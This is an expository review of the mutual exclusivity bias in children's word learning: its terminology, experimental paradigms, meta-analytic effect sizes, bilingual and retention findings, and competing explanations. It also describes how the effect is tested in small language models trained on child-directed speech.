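# Mutual exclusivity in word learning and how it is tested in language models

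## The word-learning problem and the terms needed to test it

Mutual exclusivity is young children's tendency to take a word they do not know as the name of an object they cannot yet name. Psychologists have studied it under that term since 1988. More recently, computer scientists have looked for it in neural networks, including language models that learn from text alone.

In the standard demonstration, an experimenter shows a ball and a whisk to a child who knows the word "ball" but has no word for the whisk, and says "Show me the dax." "Dax" is an invented word, so the child cannot have heard it before. Lewis, Cristiano and colleagues (2020) reviewed 48 papers in *The role of developmental change and linguistic experience in the mutual exclusivity effect* and report that children of many ages tend to pick the whisk.

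### Why the scene does not settle the meaning

The scene alone doesn't establish that "dax" means whisk. It could be a second word for the ball, or a word for the whisk's handle, its colour, metal things or whatever lies on the left. The philosopher W. V. Quine made the general point in 1960 that the situation in which someone says a word never determines what the word means. Lewis and colleagues give the example of a child in the produce aisle of a grocery store who hears "kumquat" for the first time, when an unlimited number of meanings would fit.

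Markman (1991), in *The whole-object, taxonomic, and mutual exclusivity assumptions as initial constraints on word meanings*, treats this as a problem of induction. Markman argues that even a clever adult would never work out a word's meaning by considering every hypothesis with an open mind and waiting for evidence to eliminate all but one. Yet children learn about ten new words a day from the age of one to the end of high school, according to a figure cited in *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks* (Gandhi and Lake, 2019). Markman concludes that children must start with biases that favour some hypotheses over others. The whole-object assumption leads them to favour the entire thing over its parts or material as the word's meaning. The taxonomic assumption leads them to extend a word to other things of the same kind, so that "dog" covers other dogs and not bones or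 leashes. Mutual exclusivity leads them to rule out objects that already have a name.

If the shelf holds ten kinds of fruit and the child can name eight of them, ruling those out leaves two candidates for "kumquat". This raises the child's chance of guessing correctly from one in ten to one in two.

Exclusion can also help when there is no unnamed object to choose. Suppose a child who knows "ball" hears "turquoise" while looking at a turquoise ball. Since the ball already has a name, the new word probably refers to something about it, such as its colour. Ellen Markman and Gwyn Wachtel found this kind of behaviour in the 1988 experiments that gave mutual exclusivity its name. *The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity in children's novel word learning* reports that three-year-olds in those experiments who were shown only a familiar object resisted a second name for it and took the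 new word for a part or an attribute.

### Four uses of one term

Markman and Wachtel introduced "mutual exclusivity" as the name of a hypothesis. In Markman's later wording, children begin by assuming that "each object will have one and only one label." Other researchers had used versions of the two-object procedure since at least 1974. Markman and Wachtel's 1988 paper used the procedure to test the hypothesis, and researchers then began using the name for the procedure and its results as well.

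Lewis and colleagues distinguish these uses. The mutual exclusivity *effect* is the finding that children tend to connect a new word with an object they cannot name. The *test*, or paradigm, is the set of procedures that produces this finding. The *inference* is whatever mental process leads a child who hears "dax" to reach for the whisk. A *theory* of mutual exclusivity is a proposed explanation of that inference. Markman and Wachtel's assumption of one label per object is one such theory. Others explain the inference by regularities that children learn from language, or by reasoning about what a speaker intends.

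The distinction matters because a researcher can accept the effect and reject the original theory. Lewis and colleagues point out that, without separate terms, such a researcher has to reject the name of the task that produced the data. The same confusion could also affect work on machines. A network that picks the unnamed object shows the effect, but it may not represent anything like a rule about names. Similarly, a child who simply liked new toys would reach for the whisk whatever the experimenter said.

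### Choosing an object and remembering its name

A child who picks the whisk has identified the new word's referent, the thing in the world it refers to, but may not have learned the word. In *Rapid fast mapping abilities in 2-year-olds*, Spiegel and Halberda (2011) distinguish referent selection, which is identifying the right object when the word first comes up, from referent retention, which is identifying it again at a later test.

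Performance on selection and retention can differ sharply. Horst and Samuelson (2008), in *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants*, gave two-year-olds several new names in a task with familiar and unfamiliar objects, then asked again after five minutes so that the children would have to use long-term memory. The children were excellent at selection but very poor at retention. Age does not remove this gap. Bredemann and Vlach (2021), in *Where's the Advantage?*, tested 39 preschoolers, most of them nearly four, and 24 adults. Both groups used exclusion to choose an object, but neither remembered words matched this way better than words they had matched to objects in other ways.

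Two older studies found that children retained something of a new word for more than a week, but neither shows that exclusion alone leaves a lasting memory. In 1978 Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett introduced children to an invented colour term by asking for "the chromium one" of two trays and adding that they did not want the red one. The children still knew something about the word more than a week later. In 1997 Lori Markson and Paul Bloom found that children remembered a new word after a month. Psychologists call the quick initial learning of a word "fast mapping", and some also use that phrase for mutual exclusivity. Lewis and colleagues object to using one term for both. The children in both studies had more than exclusion to go on, since Carey and Bartlett's heard an explicit contrast with a known word and Markson and Bloom's had handled or seen the object beforehand.

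This distinction limits what an ordinary test of a language model can measure. The experimenter usually trains the model, freezes it and then presents short texts. Because nothing in the frozen model changes from one text to the next, the test measures something like referent selection and has no counterpart to the five-minute delay.

### When exclusion gives the wrong answer

A learner who never accepted a second name for the same thing would fail to learn English. Gandhi and Lake give the example of a Dalmatian, which is also a "dog" and a "mammal". A child who knows "dog" and hears "Dalmatian" has to accept that both words apply to the same animal. Names overlap in other ways too. *Relations among word meanings* lists words that apply to individuals only at one stage of life, such as "baby", or only in one situation, such as "passenger". A baby also has a personal name.

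Some definitions avoid part of the difficulty by narrowing the claim. Kalashnikova, Mattock and Monaghan (2016), in *Flexible use of mutual exclusivity*, restrict the claim to basic-level words, the everyday middle level of naming that includes "dog" but not "mammal". Even for these words, they describe the use of exclusivity as flexible. Young children can learn overlapping names under certain conditions, but children who had only audio recordings of the speakers failed to accept the overlap. Kalashnikova and colleagues infer that the flexibility depends on a growing ability to use conversational context.

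Exclusion is a default that evidence can override, so one trial on which a learner fails to exclude proves little. Researchers look for a tendency over many trials. They measure how often children choose the unnamed object and, in a language model, how much and in which direction a probability changes.

### What a language model computes

A language model processes text as tokens, the units into which a program first splits the text. A common word is often one token, while a rare word may be split into several. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (Cacioli, 2026) used a collection of speech to children with about 4.07 million words, which became 6.27 million tokens, or roughly three tokens for every two words.

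Each token in the model has an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. In Cacioli's models the list has 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on model size. Tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to end up with similar embeddings. Because "dax" never occurred in training, the experimenter has to add a token for it and choose its numbers, a problem that doesn't arise when testing children.

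The model uses the embeddings of the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities add up to 1. After "look at the", a model might give "ball" a probability of 0.04 and divide the other 0.96 among thousands of other tokens. If the probability of "ball" rises, the total probability of the other tokens must fall.

Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of a probability, called the log-probability, which is measured in nats. The logarithm of 0.04 is about −3.22. If an earlier sentence about a ball raises the probability to 0.109, the log-probability rises by 1 nat to about −2.22. A rise of 1 nat always multiplies the probability by about 2.72. A fall of 1 nat from 0.04 would lower the probability to 0.015. Logarithms make rare and common nouns comparable, because going from 0.0004 to 0.00109 is also a rise of 1 nat. They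 also turn the probability of a whole sentence, which is a product of many small numbers, into a sum.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not encounter in training. To obtain it, one averages the log-probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, reverses the sign and takes the exponential:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

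An average log probability of −2.71 nats per token gives a perplexity of 15. This means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and 1 would be perfect prediction. Perplexity depends on the test text and on how the program splits it into tokens, so comparing two models means little unless they use the same text and the same tokenization.

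Models also differ in which surrounding text they can use to predict a word. An autoregressive model, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, predicts each token from the tokens before it. A masked model, such as Google's BERT, predicts a hidden token from the text on both sides. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) doubt that masked models suit the study of children, because people learn to produce sentences and masked models are not built to do so. The predictions of autoregressive models also match human reading times and eye movements. Studies of mutual exclusivity have used both kinds. BabyBERTa, a small masked model, was trained on transcripts of speech to children, but saw only one sentence at a time, which matters for any test that describes its scene over several sentences.

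### Speech to children as training text

Child-directed speech is what adults say to young children. Most transcripts of it come from the Child Language Data Exchange System (CHILDES), a public archive that dates from 1984. MacWhinney (2025), in *Understanding Language Through TalkBank*, describes it as one of 15 databases in TalkBank, a larger repository of spoken language. CHILDES covers children from infancy to age six in 47 languages, and its contributors all use one transcription format. TalkBank as a whole holds 35 gigabytes of transcripts and 12 terabytes of audio and video. A text-only model receives the transcripts without the physical context, such as a ball on the floor or a finger pointing at it.

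Bazin and colleagues note that a significant proportion of the archive is speech by children, although modellers often treat all of it as child-directed. AO-CHILDES, the English collection used in Cacioli's experiments, has 893,989 sentences, averaging between four and five words each.

Much recent work on small models centres on BabyLM, a yearly workshop and competition that began in 2023. It aims to connect research on human language learning with the training of language models, as Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*. Competitors train a model on at most 100 million words in the Strict track and at most 10 million in Strict-Small, amounts the organisers regard as human-sized. Large language models are usually trained on trillions of words, according to Bazin and colleagues.

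The limits apply to the amount of text, and a model may go through the same text about ten times. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a thousand-word article read ten times, which counts as a thousand words of text but ten thousand words of exposure. Bazin and colleagues object that an infant hears each utterance once. The organisers accept that children may replay in memory what they heard, but they judge hundreds of repetitions implausible and introduced the cap on repetitions partly for that reason.

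Despite the name, much of the text that BabyLM models train on is not speech to children. CHILDES is the largest source in the organisers' 2026 collection, with 28.4 million of its 100 million words, but children's stories from Project Gutenberg supply 25.5 million, and film subtitles, simplified Wikipedia articles and adult conversation supply nearly all the rest. Competitors may also substitute their own text. Bazin and colleagues report that only about 10 percent of the training text for the second edition's winning entry was child-directed, and that the winner of the third edition's 10-million-word track used none. A result from a BabyLM entry therefore may not show what a model can learn from speech to children. Cacioli's collection is much smaller, but its narrower focus suits that question better.

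BabyLM's own evaluations rely heavily on comparing the probabilities of two pieces of text, often a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differs in a single respect. The same technique can test naming. A text-only model cannot pick out a whisk, but an experimenter can write a scene in which one object receives a name and then measure whether that name becomes less probable for the next object. Because the model can learn only from the order and frequency of words, the question is whether the statistics of speech to children are enough to produce exclusion without any objects. Cacioli is explicit that the question is not whether such a model *ought* to exclude.

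## How mutual exclusivity is measured in children

A child can reach for the whisk for reasons unrelated to names. Some children like new things, and some know the word "ball" less well than the experimenter assumes. The standard designs differ mainly in which of these reasons they rule out.

### Choosing between objects

Markman and Wachtel's 1988 paper contains six studies, all with three- and four-year-olds. The first used a two-object choice, like the one between the ball and the whisk. Children chose the unfamiliar object about 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, according to *Patterns of Mutual Exclusivity and Retention* by Rocha-Hidalgo, Feller and colleagues. A comparison group saw the same pairs but heard a request with no new word, and they chose the familiar and unfamiliar objects about equally often. A liking for odd-looking objects therefore cannot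 explain the result by itself.

Children could pass the first study simply by attaching any new word to any new thing. The other five studies prevented this by showing only one object. In the studies of parts, the experimenter used a new word for one part of the object, then asked whether the word meant the whole thing or just the part. Children tended to choose the part if they already had a name for the whole object, and the whole object if they didn't. In the studies of materials, children who heard "pewter" used of a metal cup were more likely to treat it as a word for the metal than children who heard it used of metal tongs, which few children of that age can name. These five studies are better evidence than the two-object test that the existing name matters, because the child has no second, new object to be attracted to.

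Most later researchers still had children choose between objects. Of the 146 results that Lewis and colleagues pooled, 121 came from forced choices and 25 from eye-tracking, according to a reanalysis by Rocha-Hidalgo and colleagues. As a safeguard, researchers usually mix in trials in which the experimenter asks for the familiar object by name. Children who simply choose whatever is new will get those trials wrong. In a 2018 study by Sarah Kucker and colleagues, 18-month-olds sometimes handed over the unfamiliar object when asked for a familiar one.

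Experimenters can also make the unfamiliar object less new by letting the child play with it first. Merriman and Schuster (1991) note that in earlier studies this reversed the effect in young two-year-olds but not in older children. Two-year-olds and four-year-olds may therefore pick the same object for different reasons, with the younger children choosing it partly because it is new.

### Measuring where infants look

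Pointing games work with children from about 17 and a half months. To test younger infants, Halberda (2003), in *The development of a word-learning strategy*, measured where they looked. Each infant sat on a parent's lap in front of two monitors. One showed an object the infant had a word for, such as a car, and the other showed a phototube, an electronic component that no infant could name. The time the infant spent looking at each picture during the first three seconds, which were silent, served as a baseline. Then a recorded voice said something like "Look at that dax. Dax!" and Halberda measured looking for four more seconds. The named object then danced to music, which kept the infants interested.

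The score for a trial is the share of looking time spent on the named object after the word, minus the share spent on it during the silent period. An infant who looked at the phototube for half the silent period and 60 percent of the time after hearing "dax" would score plus 10 percentage points. An infant who looked at the phototube only because it was more interesting would look at it equally in both periods and score zero.

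The parents of all 37 infants in the final sample reported that their child knew "cup", "ball" and "car", and every age group looked more at those objects on hearing their names. The groups differed only on the new word, "dax". The 17-month-olds turned towards the phototube, the 16-month-olds stayed at chance, and the 14-month-olds turned towards the car. The 14-month-olds did this on the first trial, and by the end of the four seconds they were looking at the phototube on only 20 percent of "dax" trials.

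The word "dax" itself seems to have caused this reversal, because it did not occur when the word was left out. Halberda ran 11 more infants of about 14 months through the same procedure, except that the voice said only "Look at that," and their looking did not change. The first group had therefore not turned to the car just because young infants drift towards a familiar picture as a trial goes on, or look for something they know whenever a voice tells them to look. This means that 14-month-olds do not simply ignore a word they cannot place.

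Halberda concluded that the strategy begins at about 17 months and that children learn their first words without it. The evidence for that starting age is limited. The three age groups had 11, 10 and 16 infants, the experiment used one unfamiliar object and one invented word, and the result for the 17-month-olds only just reached statistical significance. Other studies put the onset earlier. *Use of the mutual exclusivity assumption by young word learners* (Markman, Wasow and Hansen, 2003) studied infants of 15 to 20 months, and Rocha-Hidalgo and colleagues cite it as finding the same tendency at those ages.

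### Two unknown objects

Familiar-novel trials use one object that the child can name and one that the child cannot. The experimenter can choose common words and question the parents, but cannot make every child equally sure that a ball is called "ball". A weak result may mean that the child does not exclude named objects, or that the child was not certain the familiar object had a name.

Novel-novel trials deal with this by using two unknown objects. The experimenter holds up one and says "Look at the dax," shows the other without naming it, and then asks "Can you show me the zot?" Every child has therefore had the same experience with the first object's name. In the version that Lewis and colleagues used, the experimenter also said "And this one is cool too" about the second object, so that both got some attention. The drawback is that the child must learn "dax" within seconds before it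 can exclude anything, so a child who fails may just not have learned the first name.

### Merriman and Bowman's four effects

Pointing, looking and novel-novel trials all measure which object a child links to a new word. In a 1989 monograph, the psychologists Merriman and Bowman argued that a preference for non-overlapping names should also affect children's behavior in other ways, and distinguished four effects. MacWhinney's *Commentary on Merriman and Bowman* illustrates the main ones with a child who knows "cup" but has never heard "demitasse" (a small coffee cup).

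The standard tests measure *disambiguation*, in which the child sees an ordinary cup and a demitasse, hears a request for the demitasse, and brings the right one. In *correction*, somebody tells the child that a particular cup is a demitasse, and the child decides that calling it a cup was wrong. In *rejection*, the child hears the same thing and answers "No, cup." In *restriction*, the child later sees another small cup and limits what the two words cover so that only one applies to it. MacWhinney treats restriction as a subcase of correction because the two are hard to separate in practice.

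Of the four, correction is closest to *suppression*, the result researchers look for in text-only language models. Suppression is a fall in the probability of a name after that name has been given to another object. Both concern how ready the speaker is to use an *old* word, and in both a single act of naming reduces that readiness. Rejection shows up in what the child does with the new word, and disambiguation has no direct equivalent in text because it requires a choice between things. One could measure correction by asking a child "Is this a cup?" before and after introducing the word "demitasse", much as one compares the probability of a noun before and after a sentence.

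Correction is the closest of the four effects to suppression, but they are not the same. In correction, an object loses its first name when it receives a second, whereas in suppression, one object's name becomes less likely for another object. A child who assumes that each object has one name has no reason to think that each name has one object, since many objects are called balls. The child could therefore show strong correction and still call the next object a ball.

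MacWhinney considers correction the most important of these strategies because it repairs mistakes. A child who has been calling peaches "apples" can hear "peach" and stop using "apple" for them. Correction also causes errors, as with "demitasse", since adults do call a demitasse a cup. MacWhinney says the child should correct only when neither word names a kind of the other. He also expects a correction to fade unless later experience supports it, because in his account the two words keep competing each time the child encounters the object. Deák, Yen and Pettit likewise note that preschoolers may replace an existing label with a new one.

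Merriman and Bowman argue that toddlers first learn words without a mutual exclusivity bias and develop one during their third year. They describe correction, in which children withdraw an old name, as a strategy of three- and four-year-olds, who are much older than Halberda's infants were when they began to look at the phototube. Evidence that toddlers disambiguate therefore doesn't show that they withdraw old names.

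### How large the effect is

Some studies report percentages of choices and others report time spent looking. To combine these results, researchers convert each one to Cohen's *d*, its distance from chance in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much the children in a study differ from one another.

d = (average score − chance score) / standard deviation

In one of Lewis and colleagues' own experiments, children chose the unfamiliar object on 84 percent of familiar-novel trials. Chance was 50 percent and the standard deviation was 21 percentage points, so *d* is (84 − 50) / 21, or about 1.6. A *d* of zero means the children as a group were at chance, and a negative *d* means they favoured the familiar object, as Halberda's 14-month-olds did. If scores follow a bell curve, about nine in ten children score above chance when *d* is 1.27.

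Lewis and colleagues obtained that overall value from 48 papers, some with many separate results. They included only studies of children under 12 who could see the objects, and left out experiments with contradictory cues, such as a speaker who looks at the familiar object while using the new word.

| Results pooled by Lewis and colleagues | Number of effect sizes | *d* | 95% confidence interval |
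|---|---|---|---|
| All | 146 | 1.27 | 0.99 to 1.55 |
| Familiar-novel trials, typically developing children | 101 | 1.37 | 1.00 to 1.75 |
| Novel-novel trials, typically developing children | 18 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 1.89 |
| Multilingual children | 12 | 0.57 | −0.13 to 1.28 |
| Children with developmental conditions or hearing loss | 15 | 1.46 | 0.64 to 2.27 |

These effects are very large by the standards of experimental psychology, but the rows are not directly comparable because the studies tested children of different ages. Familiar-novel and novel-novel trials have almost equal effects in the table, but when Lewis and colleagues accounted for age, the effect was 0.88 smaller for novel-novel trials. The last row has the largest effect, but it was 0.80 smaller than the effect for typically developing children of the same age.

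The effect grows with age. For typically developing children on familiar-novel trials, the fitted curve gives a *d* of about 0.9 at two years and 2.4 at four. It reaches zero at a little over 15 months, near the age at which Halberda's infants switched from one object to the other. On novel-novel trials, *d* also grows, from about 0.8 to 1.4 over the same two years. This growth is more informative because older children's better knowledge of familiar words could account for all the growth on familiar-novel trials. On novel-novel trials, children of every age learned the word "dax" less than a minute earlier, so something besides knowledge of the particular word must improve.

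The curve is uncertain, partly because the results varied far more from study to study than chance alone would produce. All but two of the 48 papers came from peer-reviewed outlets, so studies that found no effect may be missing. Researchers also used eye-tracking for the youngest children and pointing for the rest, so part of the apparent growth may come from the change of method. When Lewis and colleagues tested two- and three-year-olds with one method throughout, the children still improved with age, but much less steeply than in the pooled studies.

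### Vocabulary, age and the familiar word

In that test, 154 children in a museum played a guessing game with a cartoon fox on a tablet. They touched the picture that a recorded voice named. The unfamiliar objects were real objects with rare names, such as a funnel or a leek. On every trial, one object first appeared alone with its name, and then two appeared together. On half the trials, the voice asked for the object it had just named, to check that the children were listening and not just choosing new pictures. They chose correctly on 89 percent of these trials when the named object was familiar. When the voice used a new word, they chose the unnamed object on 84 percent of familiar-novel trials and 77 percent of novel-novel trials.

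Afterwards, each child took a 20-item vocabulary test. Children with higher scores excluded named objects more reliably, and age had no detectable effect once the statistical model included vocabulary. Because age and vocabulary rise together, separating their effects takes a sample of this size. The pooled studies could not separate them because few had measured vocabulary. Using real words slightly weakens the argument, because a child with a large vocabulary might already have known "funnel". Lewis and colleagues think this is unlikely for words as rare as "kumquat" and "dulcimer".

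Vocabulary size doesn't measure how well a child knows the name of a particular object. Grassmann, Schulze and Tomasello (2015) tested this knowledge in *Children's level of word knowledge predicts their exclusion of familiar objects*. They showed 66 German-speaking children, aged two to four, a familiar object and an unfamiliar one, and asked for one of them using an invented name. They then used a picture book to test whether each child could say the familiar object's name unprompted, could say it only when asked, or could only point to the right picture.

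When children could say the familiar object's name unprompted, two-year-olds chose the unfamiliar object 80 percent of the time and four-year-olds 94 percent. When they only understood the name, two-year-olds chose it 51 percent of the time and four-year-olds 41 percent, no better than guessing. Knowledge of the word accounted for about 16 percent of the variation in choices, and age alone for about 2 percent.

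The half-known words in this comparison also named less familiar objects. A four-year-old knows less about corkscrews than bananas, and knows the word less well too, so the corkscrew may have seemed almost as new as the novel object shown with it. A second experiment by Lewis and colleagues avoids this problem. They gave 110 children, aged two to four, novel-novel trials with unusual household objects such as a yellow drain catcher, and randomly assigned each child to hear the first object's name once, twice or three times. With each extra naming, the odds that the child would pick the other object for the second word rose by a factor of about 1.6.

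Because children were randomly assigned to hear the name more or fewer times, the extra namings must have caused the difference. The effect may not have come only from the name, though, since each repetition also drew attention to the first object, which could have made the second seem newer by comparison. Even so, the experiment clearly predicts that if a learner excludes as children do, the more often an object has been named, the less likely the learner should be to give it another name.

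### Children who learn two languages

A child who grows up with English and French hears both "dog" and "chien" for the same animal. If children rule out objects they can already name when they hear a new word because they have learned from experience that things have one name, bilingual children should do this less.

In a 2009 study, Krista Byers-Heinlein and Janet Werker showed 17- and 18-month-olds a familiar and an unfamiliar object on a screen and recorded where they looked. All the infants looked at the familiar object when they heard its name. When they heard a new word, monolingual infants looked clearly longer at the unfamiliar object, bilingual infants looked only marginally longer, and trilingual infants showed no such preference. A year later, Carmel Houston-Price and colleagues found no mutual exclusivity in bilingual infants of 17 to 22 months, and suggested that the infants'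 smaller English vocabularies might be the reason.

An experiment published in 2017 by Padmapriya Kandhadai and colleagues suggests that some bilingual infants interpret new words differently from monolingual infants. Infants of 18 months learned to associate "dog" with one picture, then saw an aqua-coloured dog and heard "zabe". They were then tested by hearing "zabe" again while they could look at an aqua cat or a purple dog. Monolingual infants looked longer at the aqua cat, as if "zabe" meant the colour, while bilingual infants looked longer at the purple dog, as if the word were a second name for dogs.

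Most later studies have not found a difference between monolingual and bilingual children in which object they choose. Rocha-Hidalgo and colleagues tested 81 monolingual and 44 bilingual two-year-olds at home, using real objects. They expected the monolingual children to do better, but the two groups performed alike. *When Language Background Does Not Matter* (Bleijlevens, Ciesla and Behne, 2025) is the most careful comparison so far. The study included 37 monolingual and 37 bilingual three-year-olds in Germany, and its methods and analysis were fixed in advance. The two groups were equally good at picking the unknown object for a new word and at remembering the word after a delay, and adults showed no difference either.

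The pooled estimate from Lewis and colleagues leaves open whether multilingual and monolingual children differ. The interval for multilingual children includes zero, and the difference between the groups, after adjusting for age, falls just short of conventional significance (*p* = 0.06). Their search also ended in 2017, before much of the work that found no difference. Bleijlevens and colleagues point to other weaknesses in the older studies. Many samples were small and included fewer bilingual than monolingual children. Some researchers tested each group against chance but never compared the two directly, and many tested bilingual children in their weaker language.

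Age probably explains part of the conflict. The clearest differences between monolingual and bilingual children come from infants of about a year and a half. Exclusion is only just appearing in monolingual children at that age, and a less secure grasp of "ball" could easily erase it. Bleijlevens and colleagues found no gap between the two groups at age three, which is evidence against the idea that bilingual children gradually learn that exclusion is unreliable and give it up. If they did, the gap should widen as children hear more of both languages.

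Their null result also has limits. They chose the sample size to give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference in retention they had assumed, so they could have missed a smaller one. Every bilingual child in the study had German, the language of the test, as a first language. This allows a fair comparison of word-learning strategies but provides little evidence about children who have to guess at words in a language they hear less often. On present evidence, growing up with two languages may delay the effect or make it more fragile in infancy, but it does not stop children from developing it.

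### What children remember afterwards

Children can choose the right object for a new word before they can remember the word. In a 2013 looking study by Ricardo Bion and colleagues, 18-month-olds struggled to choose the right object and did not retain its name. At 24 months they chose well but generally forgot the name, and by 30 months they could do both. Horst and Samuelson's two-year-olds were similar to the 24-month-olds. They chose well on trials with two familiar objects and one unfamiliar one, but remembered little after five minutes.

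Bilingual children may begin to retain words learned by exclusion somewhat later. In the home study, monolingual and bilingual two-year-olds chose equally well, but the monolingual children remembered some of the words while the bilingual children were at chance. Repnik and colleagues found a similar difference in 2021 among children of 18 to 30 months. Both groups retained words that the experimenter had taught directly, by showing an object alone and repeating its name, but only the monolingual children retained words they had worked out by exclusion. That study is flawed because some of its memory trials came before the trials on which the children were supposed to learn the words. If the difference is real at age two, the German results suggest that it is gone by age three.

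Toddlers may forget words they matched to objects by exclusion simply because toddlers have poor memories. Testing whether exclusion itself helps or harms memory requires older children and a comparison with words they matched to objects in some other way. Bredemann and Vlach made this comparison with preschoolers by naming every unknown object twice. A child first saw a key and an unknown object and heard "Which one is the wug?" Right afterwards, the child saw the same unknown object next to a sock and heard "Which one is the dax?" Both objects already had names by then, so the child could not answer by exclusion.

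The children chose the unknown object on 79 percent of trials for the first word and 58 percent for the second, which was not reliably different from chance. Five minutes later, they saw three objects and had to pick the one that matched a given word. They were right on 46 percent of trials for first words and 43 percent for second words, where chance was 33 percent. Adults remembered more, with 59 percent correct for first words and 60 percent for second words.

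Bredemann and Vlach also argue that children forget words learned by exclusion *faster*, because performance on first names fell by 33 points and on second names by only 14. This is the weaker part of their case. First names started much higher and both kinds of word ended up at nearly the same level, not far above guessing, so the drop for first names was bound to be larger. The memory test also had three options, while the earlier test had two.

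Two follow-up experiments tested whether the design had caused the forgetting. In the first, 30 children did a shorter version, in case 40 new words had been too many, and they still forgot. In the second, 85 children heard the second name immediately, only after all the first names, or not at all. They forgot first names at the same rate in all three conditions, so hearing a second name had not caused the forgetting.

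The delay did change how the children treated the second name. Children who heard it right away applied it to the already named object on 49 percent of trials, down from 75 percent for the first name. Those who heard it later did so on 77 percent of trials, only slightly less than the 85 percent for the first name. They treated the object almost as if it had no name, probably because many of them had forgotten the first one.

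## Why children exclude named objects: the explanations and their experiments

A child who reaches for the whisk on hearing "dax" may be following a rule about names, thinking about what the speaker would otherwise have said, choosing the newest object in view, or responding to the stress on the word. All of these lead to the same choice in the standard task, so researchers have had to design tasks in which they lead to different choices.

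### A rule about names

On Markman's account, a child who sees an apple and a papaya and hears someone ask for the "papaya" rules out the apple because the child already knows a name for it. Le and Barner (2026) point out in *The role of epistemic reasoning in mutual exclusivity inferences* that this inference relies only on the child's own knowledge of words, not on what the speaker knows.

The best evidence for such a rule is still Markman and Wachtel's work with single objects, such as the pewter cup and tongs. Supporters also point to how early exclusion appears. Le and Barner cite a 2021 study by Pomiechowska and colleagues in which infants excluded known objects at 12 months, when their understanding of other minds is still rudimentary. But researchers disagree about how rudimentary it is. Some report that 15- to 18-month-olds understand that another person can hold a false belief,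 while others have failed to replicate such findings.

One difficulty is that children do use several words for one thing. In *By any other name* (2001), Deák, Yen and Pettit studied when children do this. In one experiment, 40 three- and four-year-olds learned new words for objects they could already name. The children showed a correction effect but still produced more than two words per object. In another, children's readiness to give an object several names was unrelated to their tendency to match new words with unfamiliar objects. If a single rule governed both, the children with the strongest tendency to match new words with unfamiliar objects should have been the most reluctant to use a second name.

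Markman's defenders can answer that the rule is only a default, and that children have good reason to drop it when an experimenter teaches them a second name. This accounts for the 40 children who learned extra words, but not for why the two tendencies were unrelated, though a missing correlation is weak evidence by itself.

### Reasoning about the speaker

The psychologist Eve Clark proposed a looser principle, contrast, which holds that different words differ in meaning. Contrast alone does not lead the child to the whisk, because "dax" could differ in meaning from "ball" and still apply to the ball, just as "dog" and "animal" differ in meaning but both apply to the same dog. On this account, the child must also think about the speaker.

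In Le and Barner's example, the child assumes that the speaker is trying to be understood and knows the word "apple". The child reasons that a speaker who wanted the apple would have said "apple", so a speaker who says "papaya" must want the other fruit. This explanation draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who explained how listeners work out what people mean from what they could have said but did not.

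If children reason like this, they should stop excluding named objects when the speaker could not have known the familiar word. In 1990, Au and Glusman had one experimenter teach children a name for an object. A second experimenter, who had been away, then used a different word to ask for an object. The children excluded the named object when both experimenters spoke the same language, but chose at random when one spoke English and the other Spanish. In 2010, Diesendruck, Carmel and Markson found that children also stopped excluding named objects when the speaker had called a cup a "ball".

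Neither result settles the matter, because children may discount what foreign or error-prone speakers say without working out which words those speakers know. A speaker's past accuracy does not always matter either. In *The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity*, Banerjee and Gangopadhyay (2026) taught new words to 24 children aged four to seven. The children remembered new names for new objects whether or not the speaker had named things correctly before, but did poorly when a speaker gave a new name to a familiar object. The sample is small, but the clash with a known name seems to have mattered more than trust in the speaker. A proper test of Clark's account needs a speaker who is competent in the language but happens not to know one particular word.

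### A puppet who misses the lesson

Diesendruck and Markson (2001), in *Children's Avoidance of Lexical Overlap*, used a puppet called Percy as such a speaker. They first found that three-year-olds treat a new fact about an object much as they treat a new name. After hearing a fact about one object, a child tends to match a different fact with the other object. Markman's rule covers only names, so it cannot explain this.

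One experiment varied what the speaker, a puppet named Percy, had heard. The experimenter showed a three-year-old two unfamiliar objects and said of one, "This is a dax," while Percy either listened or slept in his house, where he could hear nothing. Percy then asked for "the bem". Children gave him the unnamed object whether or not he had been listening. In another condition, the experimenter told them a fact about one object ("I got this for Christmas") instead of its name, and Percy asked for "the one from Mexico". Children then reliably chose the other object only if Percy had been listening.

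Diesendruck and Markson concluded that children assume everyone who speaks a language knows its names for things, but not private facts about those things. On this reading, children think Percy knows "dax" even though he slept through the lesson. At the end, 63 percent of the children in the condition where Percy had been away said that he knew the toys' names.

Srinivasan, Foushee and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Conventionality and the Role of Epistemic Reasoning*, pointed out that the children may not have thought about Percy at all. A child who has learned that "dax" is the proper word for a thing can expect people to use it, just as we can expect drivers to keep to the right without asking whether each one has read the law. The closing question was also weak evidence, because someone who keeps asking for "the bem" obviously knows some names.

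Srinivasan and colleagues therefore used names that Percy could not have known. The experimenter asked the child, "Should we call it a dax or a zev?" and accepted the answer instead of teaching a name. In their first experiment, with 66 children averaging just under four years old, the children picked the unnamed object on 67 percent of trials when they had chosen the name during Percy's nap, and on 70 percent when the experimenter had taught it during his nap. Guessing would have given 50 percent.

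In two further experiments, the experimenter also asked on each trial whether Percy knew the name.

| Group and type of name | Chose the unnamed object: Percy present / absent | Said Percy knew the name: present / absent |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, made-up name | 99% / 90% | 94% / 0% |
| Adults, taught name | 96% / 85% | 99% / 5% |
| Children of about 4½ to 6, made-up name | 74% / 72% | 54% / 15% |
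| Children of about 4½ to 6, taught name | 81% / 65% | 71% / 35% |
| Children of about 3 to 4½, made-up name | 56% / 42% | 67% / 39% |
| Children of about 3 to 4½, taught name | 57% / 72% | 62% / 51% |

The top row is the hardest for Clark's account to explain. No adult said that the sleeping Percy knew the made-up name, yet adults still excluded the object on 90 percent of trials. The low figures for the youngest children are harder to interpret, because the extra question came between the naming and the request, and the children may have forgotten the name by then. Scores on a test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and want, did not predict children's choices in either of these experiments, although they had in the first one.

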